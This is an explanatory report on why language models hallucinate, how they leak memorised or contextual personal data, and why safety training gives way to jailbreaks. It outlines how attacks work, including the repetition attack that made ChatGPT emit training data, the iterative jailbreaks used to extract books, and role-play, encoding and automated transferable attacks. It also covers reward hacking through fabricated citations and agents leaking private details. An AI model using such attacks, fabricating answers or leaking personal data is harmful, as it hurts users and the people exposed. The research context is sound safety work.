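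A drop in AI use probably doesn't explain the decline. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, filed in two California counties in 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. But lawyers may have become better at checking citations before they file. The database mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it can't show how often the models invent it.

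### Why prediction training produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that predicts text well has to produce some errors. A model could avoid errors by reciting its training text or by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be bad at predicting new text.

Their proof compares writing a statement with judging one. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Then make a test, which they call Is-It-Valid, in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without any new training: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as "error" otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ is the probability that it writes an error when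 generating text, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements really occur.

The bound follows from the two ways the model can fail the test. It can accept an error, which means it gives that error a substantial probability and will sometimes write it. It can also reject valid statements. If the rejected valid statements make up a tenth of real text, a calibrated model must also put about a tenth of its own output below the threshold. Valid statements below the threshold can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, so the rest of that tenth consists of errors. The factor of 2 appears because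 valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

A birthday question has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If "I don't know" also counts as valid, the ratio of valid to wrong answers is 2/364, or about half a per cent. A perfectly calibrated model that misjudges 10 per cent of the test items will therefore give wrong birthdays at least 19 per cent of the time.

Ordinary prediction training tends to keep $\delta$ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that adjustment.

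### Why facts seen once matter

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain summary of the paper, contrasts spelling with a pet's birthday. Spelling follows patterns, so a larger model stops making spelling mistakes, but the rest of the training text doesn't help it work out a birthday it has never seen.

To estimate how many such facts there are, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of every 100 birthday mentions in a sample concern someone who appears only once, then the chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is about 20 per cent. The share of mentions that appear exactly once is the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. With $N$ training examples, the error rate satisfies the following with at least 99 per cent probability:

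$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the bound is just under 19 per cent. With a million examples instead, it is less than 8 per cent, because the third term is much larger in smaller samples.

This result uses the number of facts the model saw once to estimate how many it never saw, which are the ones it has to guess. The model may have memorised the birthdays it saw once, so the result does not mean that it must get those wrong.

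Some errors occur on questions that have knowable answers and that a better model could answer. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text, which the proof doesn't cover because it assumes that the text is true.

### How far the mathematics reaches

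The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a program is consistent with the theorem because it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. The theorem therefore explains where errors start, but not why a company's later training leaves so many of them in place.

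The bound on facts seen once also assumes that every answer is random and independent of the others. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but many facts do not. For example, a model may be able to work out the sum of two numbers even if it has never seen that sum.

An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala made a similar assumption, which Das and Srivastava (2026) examine in *Innovation*. In that framework, a fact is anything the source of the training text could have produced, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. Das and Srivastava prove that even a badly calibrated model usually can't avoid hallucinating. Any model that produces statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, and more data alone does not prevent it. Calibration is therefore not the essential cause, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements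 are equally likely to be facts, because a model that can't tell true unseen statements from false ones can only guess when it produces something new.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) groups rival theories of hallucination by cause. Some trace it to problems that no program can compute, and others to the detail lost when a model compresses more knowledge than it can store. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) discusses a reply to the theories based on computability. Some errors are unavoidable over infinitely many possible inputs, but enough good data and suitable training can make their probability arbitrarily close to zero, which matters more to someone using a chatbot.

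### What tuning did to calibration

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after preference tuning on multiple-choice exam questions. It used the probability the model gave each answer letter as a measure of the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70 per cent. Before tuning, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points. Afterwards it was 7.4 points.

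The preference-tuning objective makes such a change unsurprising. As in the brain example, training can push an answer's probability far above the share of labellers who preferred it. The probability then reflects how strongly training favoured the answer instead of how often such an answer occurs in text or is true.

Kalai and colleagues reprint the GPT-4 plots as evidence that base models are often calibrated and tuned ones may not be. Vempala goes further in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, claiming that later training destroys calibration. The GPT-4 result supports a more limited claim, because it covers one model choosing among four answer letters and does not measure how often the model is right when it says "I'm certain" in a chat.

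Newer work suggests that tuned models retain useful information about confidence. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) review studies that extracted well-calibrated confidence scores from modern models. They think current models are still poor at putting that uncertainty into words.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that picks a random birthday for each of 365 strangers can expect to earn one point and make 364 false statements, while a model that answers "I don't know" every time earns nothing.

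Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to state the confidence threshold $t$ in the question. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper lists 2, but its formula gives 3.) The table shows the expected score for an answer at four levels of confidence, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

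| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 0.75) | Penalty 9 ($t$ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. They therefore think another hallucination test would achieve little while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. They want penalties for wrong answers in the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench.

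Giving the model a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess. When the search finds nothing reliable, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting failure.

### Whether the incentive is really the cause

The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows what a model would do if training pushed it towards the highest benchmark score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, claiming that they favour confident answers whether or not they are correct. That is plausible, since the reward model used to train Claude 2 often scored a persuasive falsehood above a bare correction. But preference tuning has also reduced some hallucinations, as in InstructGPT.

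Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the incentive explanation on invented references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it was meant to measure. Naboulsi asked open models at different stages of training 900 questions about law, science and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. The fabrication rate was 4.8 per cent in base models and 56.7 per cent after further training.

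Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the further-trained models, but not in the three original base models. The difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. Answer length alone did not explain the increase, because asking for citations produced more fabrication than asking for an answer of similar length. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without information on which works existed. It ranked the further-trained models' output higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

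One important prediction of the reward-hacking explanation failed. If training had taught models to fabricate where doing so earned the most reward, the increase should have been larger on those questions. Naboulsi did not find this pattern, either with the original 12 models or after adding three more. A model that had only learned to follow instructions would also produce more citations, some of them false, when a user asked for them. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. Settling the question would require training the same model with different rewards.

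### What honesty would cost

A penalty for wrong answers sets how confident a model should be before it answers, but does not help it recognise which of its answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues distinguish this ability, which they call discrimination, from calibration. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

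The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, most models score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

They simulated a well-calibrated model with a discrimination score of 0.71 that got a quarter of its answers wrong. To bring the error rate down to 5 per cent, it had to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would go from 75 right and 25 wrong to about 36 right and 2 wrong, and it would decline the other 62. Even with a score of 0.85, it would lose about 28 per cent of its correct answers. The loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above, well above what any method they know of achieves on such questions.

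This is the best objection to treating grading as the main obstacle. Even if every benchmark penalized wrong answers, developers would still have to choose between a chatbot that is often wrong and one that often declines to answer, and many customers would dislike the second. To avoid this choice, Yona and colleagues suggest letting the model give its best guess, but having it word the answer as a guess whenever it would be likely to answer differently if asked again. That would keep most of the useful answers, but it would not help with errors the model is consistently confident about, and it depends on users paying attention to the wording.

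### The rise OpenAI measured in o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. The system card it published that day included results on PersonQA, an internal test of questions about public figures. On this test, o3 hallucinated 33 per cent of the time and o4-mini 48 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the older reasoning model o1.

OpenAI expected the smaller o4-mini to know less and hallucinate more. It observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so produced more correct claims as well as more false ones. o3's accuracy was 59 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for o1, so a benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong would rank o3 higher.

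Applying Kalai and colleagues' penalties to these results changes the ranking. The table gives the score per 100 questions, assuming that both published rates are shares of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 47 | 31 | −1 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 59 | 26 | −40 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 36 | −12 | −108 |

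With no penalty, o3 scores higher than o1, but a penalty of one point is enough to put o1 ahead. On the same assumption, o1 declined to answer or gave no clear answer on 37 per cent of the questions, and o3 on 8 per cent. The models received no instructions about penalties and might have behaved differently if they had.

Results on other tasks are consistent with this. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, which tested models on finding the causes of safety incidents, o3 hallucinated in 61 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 32 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11 per cent. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucination and made models less likely to decline a question. Reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer, as with the letters in "DEEPSEEK", but it can't recover a fact that the model never learned.

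OpenAI measured and published the higher hallucination rates in o3 and o4-mini, and released the models anyway. Sixteen days later, it promised to let hallucination block a launch.

### Rates in newer models

OpenAI's next generation of models made fewer errors, largely by declining to answer more questions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI compared o4-mini with a small reasoning version of GPT-5, released in August 2025. The GPT-5 model got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the other 52 per cent. The older o4-mini got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined 1 per cent.

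The older model still scores higher on accuracy, which illustrates Kalai and colleagues' point about leaderboards. But the comparison weakens their claim that benchmarks have to change first. OpenAI cut the error rate by about two thirds while the popular benchmarks still rewarded guesses, so a developer that wants a more cautious model can train one. Even so, with a penalty of 3, the newer model would score −56 per 100 questions, worse than a program that always answered "I don't know".

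Hallucination rates differ widely among models from 2026. The website Live in the Future gives rates of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, all of which have since had successors. These rates come from AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, and aren't directly comparable with those for PersonQA because they cover only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. They measure how often the model gave a wrong answer to those questions instead of declining or answering in part. GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 86 per cent of the remaining 43 per cent, so it was wrong on about 37 per cent of the whole test.

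That is still a lot of false answers for such a knowledgeable model. It also fits Yona and colleagues' view that most recent progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts, while their ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge has improved much less.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these rates depend on the test's answer key being correct, and some answer keys are now out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared five popular factuality benchmarks with up-to-date sources and ran eight models released in different years on those benchmarks. A considerable portion of the questions had outdated answers, which made the models' scores unreliable.

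For example, a benchmark written in 2021 might include the question "Who is prime minister of the United Kingdom?" and list Boris Johnson as the answer. An older model that answers "Boris Johnson" is marked correct, while a newer model that names the current prime minister is marked wrong, and the developer may record its correct answer as a hallucination. The newer model can therefore look less truthful than its predecessor because its answers are more up to date.

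Penalties for wrong answers make this problem worse. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers in a benchmark's answer key are out of date, and a model answers every question correctly as of today. It scores 950 points under ordinary grading, but only 800 if each answer marked wrong also loses 3 points. Training on the second score would teach the model to abstain on questions it can answer correctly. Developers who adopt Kalai and colleagues' proposal would need to check their answer keys much more often.

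Checking each answer on the live web avoids a fixed answer key but can introduce similar errors. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to judge whether cited works existed. During the study, the model's searches became less reliable, and it sometimes failed to confirm real works. Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds.

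## Privacy leakage: memorised training data and exposed conversations

If a chatbot gives out a stranger's email address, the address may be a hallucination. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) warns that when a sentence calls for an address, a model will almost always supply something in the right format, whether or not it exists. If the address is real, the reply may be a privacy leak.

People use "privacy leakage" for three different events. A model can reproduce personal data from its training text. It can disclose something from its context, meaning the current conversation, a document it has retrieved or its memory of earlier chats. The software around the model can also show one user's chats to someone else. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) separates the first two by not counting an item as a training-data leak if it was already in the context. Both depend on how the developer trained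 the model, so a test of its replies can in principle catch them, unlike a fault in the surrounding software.

### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a piece of text if its parameters store that text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to write the text out. Extraction proves memorisation, but a model can also have memorised text that nobody has found a way to extract (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

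The best-known study of this is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023). They use two definitions, in which $X$ is the training text and $\text{Gen}(p)$ is what the model writes in response to a prompt $p$.

- A passage $x$ from $X$ is **extractably memorised** if someone without access to $X$ can construct a prompt $p$ such that $\text{Gen}(p) = x$.
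- It is **discoverably memorised** if $X$ contains some text $p$ followed directly by $x$, and $\text{Gen}(p) = x$.

Suppose a web page in the training text gives a plumber's name followed by her home address. A developer can test for discoverable memorisation by entering the words before the address and checking whether the model outputs the address. An attacker who has never seen the page has to find some other input that produces it.

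Nasr and colleagues compared two tests for memorised training data on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data, and each test missed passages that the other found. The model completed 5,010 of the sampled passages when given their true openings. Random prompting extracted 1,799 of those, plus another 618 passages that the completion test had missed.

Any two writers will sometimes use the same five words, so a short match is weak evidence of memorisation. The researchers therefore counted only exact copies of at least 50 tokens (word fragments), or about 37 words. They chose that length by comparing recent news articles with older training data. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

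### What ChatGPT gave away for $200

Nasr and colleagues first tried the standard extraction method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. The method seemed to work very badly, because ChatGPT copied less training data than any other model they tested, including much smaller ones.

While working on another paper, one of the team had noticed that a certain repetitive task eventually made ChatGPT drop its chat style and produce text like a base model's. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from the web. The table gives the share of each model's output that belonged to a copied passage. The last figure is calculated from the paper's finding that the new attack produced about 150 times as much copied text as the standard method.

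| Model and method | Share of output copied |
|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B, standard method | 0.03% |
| GPT-2, standard method | 0.14% |
| LLaMA 65B, standard method | 0.79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, standard method | 0.85% |
| ChatGPT, standard method | 0.02% |
| ChatGPT, new attack | about 3% |

The team spent $200 on usage fees and recovered more than 10,000 different passages, including paragraphs from novels, computer code and people's contact details. The longest was over 4,000 characters long and came from a website's terms of service.

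OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers combined four large public collections of web text, totalling nine terabytes, and searched them for exact matches to the model's outputs. This method undercounts the copying. When they checked 494 outputs by hand with a search engine, they found 150 on the web but only 70 in the combined collection.

The researchers also checked 15,000 of the outputs for personal data and found that 16.9 per cent contained memorised personal information. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal data, 85.8 per cent really did. These rates apply to text produced by the attack, not to ordinary ChatGPT answers. The search covered phone numbers, home addresses, social media handles and web addresses, some of which are much more sensitive than others.

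How much more ChatGPT had memorised is uncertain. Over 93 per cent of the extracted passages had turned up only once, which suggests that many others remained. Using the same idea of Turing's that Kalai and colleagues applied to rare birthdays, the team estimated that ChatGPT had memorised at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences. They think the true figure is far higher, perhaps a gigabyte of text, but the gigabyte estimate assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages as GPT-Neo 6B did.

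### How tuning hid the problem

A follow-up experiment produced the most important result for pre-release testing. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, so they knew the model had memorised them. They gave ChatGPT each passage without its last 50 tokens and asked for the rest. It completed only 3.5 per cent exactly and came close in another 4 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model without the chat training, completed 75 per cent of the same passages.

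The usual test for memorisation depends on the model continuing a text, but tuning had taught ChatGPT to answer like an assistant instead. A developer who ran that test on the finished chatbot would have concluded that it had memorised almost nothing, even though the memorised passages were still there.

No publication describes what privacy tests OpenAI ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nasr and colleagues suspect it ran some, because OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4 and the coding assistant Copilot discuss privacy analysis. It is therefore unclear whether testing missed the leak or OpenAI never tested for it. Ordinary use hadn't exposed the leak either, although about a hundred million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' post about their findings. A few outsiders had spotted the odd behaviour in August 2023 without realising that the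 text was training data.

The researchers want developers to test the base model, the tuned model and the complete product. They acknowledge that a base model's bad results may be a poor guide to the chatbot's behaviour, because tuning is meant to stop problems such as hate speech. This objection is weaker for memorisation, because testing the base model shows what private data an attacker could get if the tuning failed, though not how often users will see it.

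*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares the stages more directly, using Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. It measured how much of several books the model could reproduce from plot summaries. The base model reproduced up to 92 per cent of a book's words, and the instruction-tuned model between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent. After the tuned model was trained further on novels by Haruki Murakami, the share it reproduced of books by other writers rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent.

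Cooper, who also worked on the ChatGPT study, considers these coverage figures invalid. The figures include any run of five matching words in any of 100 attempts per excerpt, and the plot summaries supplied names, events and some of the original wording. A capable model could therefore produce many short matches without having memorised the book. Cooper wants the test repeated on books published after the model's training, where every match would be a false alarm.

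In a revised version of their paper, Liu and colleagues compared a book with text generated from summaries of an unrelated one. Coverage averaged 11.1 per cent, so the results for the tuned Llama model are not far above chance. But that comparison can't show how many matches come from a summary of the right book. The revised paper also reports that, for commercial models trained on Murakami's novels, 76.6 per cent of the covered words fell in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent in runs of 50 or more.

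The percentages are too uncertain to show how much of a typical book these models contain. The narrower conclusion is better supported, because Cooper accepts that the passages of several hundred words are genuine and that further training can bring back text that tuning had hidden.

### Patching an attack without removing the vulnerability

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular way of attacking it. *Extracting training data from ChatGPT* applies this distinction to language models. A developer can stop the exploit by blocking the repetitive task with a filter or training the model to refuse it. Neither measure removes the vulnerability, which is that the model has memorised its training text and can be pushed out of its chat behaviour.

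The team told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and published it 90 days later. The attack was specific to GPT-3.5 Turbo and, as far as they knew, didn't work on any other production model they had tested. Their peer-reviewed follow-up, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two other attacks that undo a model's tuning and recover thousands of training examples. According to Cooper, some of the experiments used OpenAI's service that lets customers train ChatGPT on their own data. The further training weakened the model's tuning, and it then reproduced parts of *New York Times* articles. A filter against repetitive tasks would not have prevented this.

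Removing the vulnerability means changing what the model memorises. Models memorise duplicated text more readily, so developers delete repeated documents before training. In the 2023 study, however, Nasr and colleagues extracted about as many passages from open Pythia models trained on deduplicated data as from the other Pythia models. They think the deduplication was too coarse, since it left many repeated passages inside otherwise different documents.

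### Whole books from production models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models on 13 books in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave a model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that tries random variations of a request until one succeeds. The table gives the results for the first *Harry Potter* novel. The costs shown cover only the requests to continue.

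| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

These figures count only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, a much stricter standard than five-word matches. The researchers also tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and, as expected, could not extract it from any of them.

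The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one. GPT-4.1's figure is also low partly because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, so it may have memorised much more than the researchers extracted. But *Harry Potter* was an unusually easy target. Most of their attempts recovered a tenth of the book or less, even though they mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised.

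Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. Ninety days later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models now have successors, and these results are only indirect evidence about the newer models.

Models memorise novels much more easily than most private data. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* notes that the amount of text that can be extracted grows with the model's size and the number of copies of the text in its training data. A bestseller may appear in full many times, while a private person's address may appear once. The book results therefore can't show how many addresses a model would reveal, but they do show that two years after the ChatGPT attack, the safeguards on leading commercial models still didn't reliably stop extraction.

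### Harmless training that brings back addresses

Training unrelated to privacy can change how easily a model reveals personal data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three tuned models by rewarding correct answers to 1,052 factual questions, none of which contained email addresses or other personal identifiers. They asked the models, before and after this training, for the email addresses of 200 former employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose internal emails a US regulator had made public. They left out addresses that a model could guess from the person's name.

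| Model | Addresses recalled before, of 200 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 |

The researchers had also made up 100 employees with addresses that appear nowhere in the emails. Recall of those addresses stayed at zero, so more guessing does not explain the increase. Most likely, practice at retrieving obscure facts helped the models retrieve other things they had memorised.

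Other common measures hardly changed after this training. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78 per cent of the requests both before and after it, and general knowledge scores stayed within a narrow range. A developer who checked only capability and refusals would have seen no warning.

The effect could be smaller in commercial training. Zhang and Mireshghallah reported each model at the point in training where it leaked most, and they trained without a penalty for moving away from the original model. Their capability check had only 60 questions, and the Enron emails are unusual because they are public and researchers have used them for decades. Still, rewarding correct answers is now a standard part of training, so the effect is worth testing on other kinds of personal data.

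### Telling the wrong person

A chatbot also learns personal facts from its users. Whether it should repeat them depends on who will receive them. An assistant that knows about a user's miscarriage may need to mention it when booking a medical appointment, but not when emailing the user's landlord. Researchers call this standard contextual integrity, a term from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this standard, information should move only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where someone shared it.

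*Loose Lips* (2026) traces the tests back to ConfAIde, a 2024 benchmark that checked whether models could recognise inappropriate sharing. Later tests check what a model does. In PrivacyLens, for example, the model acts as an agent with access to personal information and must complete a task such as sending an email. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the model fails if its final action shares information that is inappropriate for the recipient.

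Agents still failed such tests often in 2026. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) examined what Google's Gemini put into emails when it could draw on its memory of a user. Gemini disclosed 59 of the personal details tested (71 per cent) at least once, and its overall leakage rate was 31.9 per cent. None of these details came from the conversation in which the user asked for the email. They included an immigration status, treatment after a miscarriage and heavy drinking with blackouts. The paper presents this as a proof of concept on one assistant, so the figures don't estimate how often Gemini leaks personal details in ordinary use.

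The rate for identifiers was much lower, at 10 per cent. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found the same difference in a broader comparison of agents, which protected credit card numbers and similar identifiers far better than information such as personal preferences. Models seem to have learned to protect data that looks secret in any setting, but to be much worse at judging whether a particular person should know a particular fact. A test made up mostly of card numbers would therefore overstate how well they protect privacy.

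Running each task only once also understates leakage. In *AgentCIScope*, repeating each task five times raised the leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points. A leak that occurs in 5 per cent of independent runs, for example, has a 23 per cent chance of appearing at least once in five. *Loose Lips* similarly criticises CIMemories, a test of what models reveal from stored memories, because each item is a single decision, whereas two agents in a long exchange can draw information out of each other bit by bit.

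A model can leak a secret without stating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a secret number that eight commercial models had to protect could be worked out from their answers to unrelated requests. GPT-5.4 nano was among the more resistant models, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the full GPT-5.4 were not. A test that searches replies for the secret itself would miss this kind of leak.

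Developers can reduce contextual leaks without retraining the model. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) adds a planning step in which an agent assesses who will receive the information and what they could infer from it. This cut privacy failures by 53 to 80 per cent but made the agents less useful, by an amount that varied between models. *Privacy Collapse* reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can damage a model's handling of contextual privacy, so privacy test results may not hold after a customer adapts the model.

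### When the product exposes the chats

On 20 March 2023, a change to OpenAI's servers triggered a bug in the software that ChatGPT used to store user data temporarily, not in the language model. If the system cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the next person whose request used the same connection could receive data meant for someone else. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the bug may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and added checks that stored data belongs to the user requesting it.

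In summer 2025, a ChatGPT feature exposed users' conversations while working as designed. Users who shared a conversation could tick a box to make it discoverable by search engines. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* reports that many apparently misunderstood the option or ticked it by accident. The magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 conversations in Google's results, some of them about users' mental health. OpenAI announced on 31 July that it had removed the option (The Washington Times, 2025). Three weeks later, Fortune (2025) described a similar problem with xAI's Grok chatbot, whose share button did not warn users that their chats could become public. Watching a few dozen people use either feature would probably have revealed the problem before launch.

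## Jailbreaks: why safety training gives way and how robustness is measured

A chatbot can flatter or misinform someone who asked an innocent question. A jailbreak needs an attacker, who keeps changing a request until the model complies. Users have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT since its first release, and developers soon trained their models against the ones in circulation. New ones kept working. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced the problem to two features of training:

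- **Competing objectives.** Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can set these aims against each other, for instance by attaching harmless-looking instructions that leave little room for a refusal.
- **Mismatched generalisation.** A base model learns from far more varied text than safety training covers, so it picks up rare languages, codes and formats. It may understand a harmful request in one of these forms without ever having had training to refuse it.

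They tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests. Sixteen were the harmful examples in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and they adapted the other 16 from Anthropic's red-teaming data, so the models faced the kind of request their makers had already used in safety work. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
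| Popular role-play jailbreak | 75 | 0 |
| Best single attack on each model | 94 | 84 |
| Any of 28 attacks | 100 | 100 |

A developer that tested only the requests as written would have been satisfied with both models. Also testing the role-play jailbreak would have revealed GPT-4's weakness but made Claude look safe. Evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and the model even refused a harmless request in that form. Claude seems to have learned to resist one style of attack, but other styles still worked.

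Wei and colleagues also had evidence for both causes. One attack used instructions that made it awkward to refuse. It worked on a quarter of the requests to GPT-4, but never when the instructions were reversed. Another attack encoded the request, and GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable. It gave a harmful answer 34 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't understand the request.

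The study counted any on-topic answer as harmful, accurate or not. Both models were closed, so the researchers could test their explanation only from outside. But the explanation has held up fairly well. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence of mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques. The theory behind these attacks is that a model can resist each technique separately and still fail when they are combined.

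### Attacks that transfer between models

The same month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a program could find jailbreaks. The program searched for attacks using small open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, and got one of them to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. The researchers then tried the attacks on commercial models that they could reach only through the public interface. The attacks succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66 per cent on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1 per cent on Claude.

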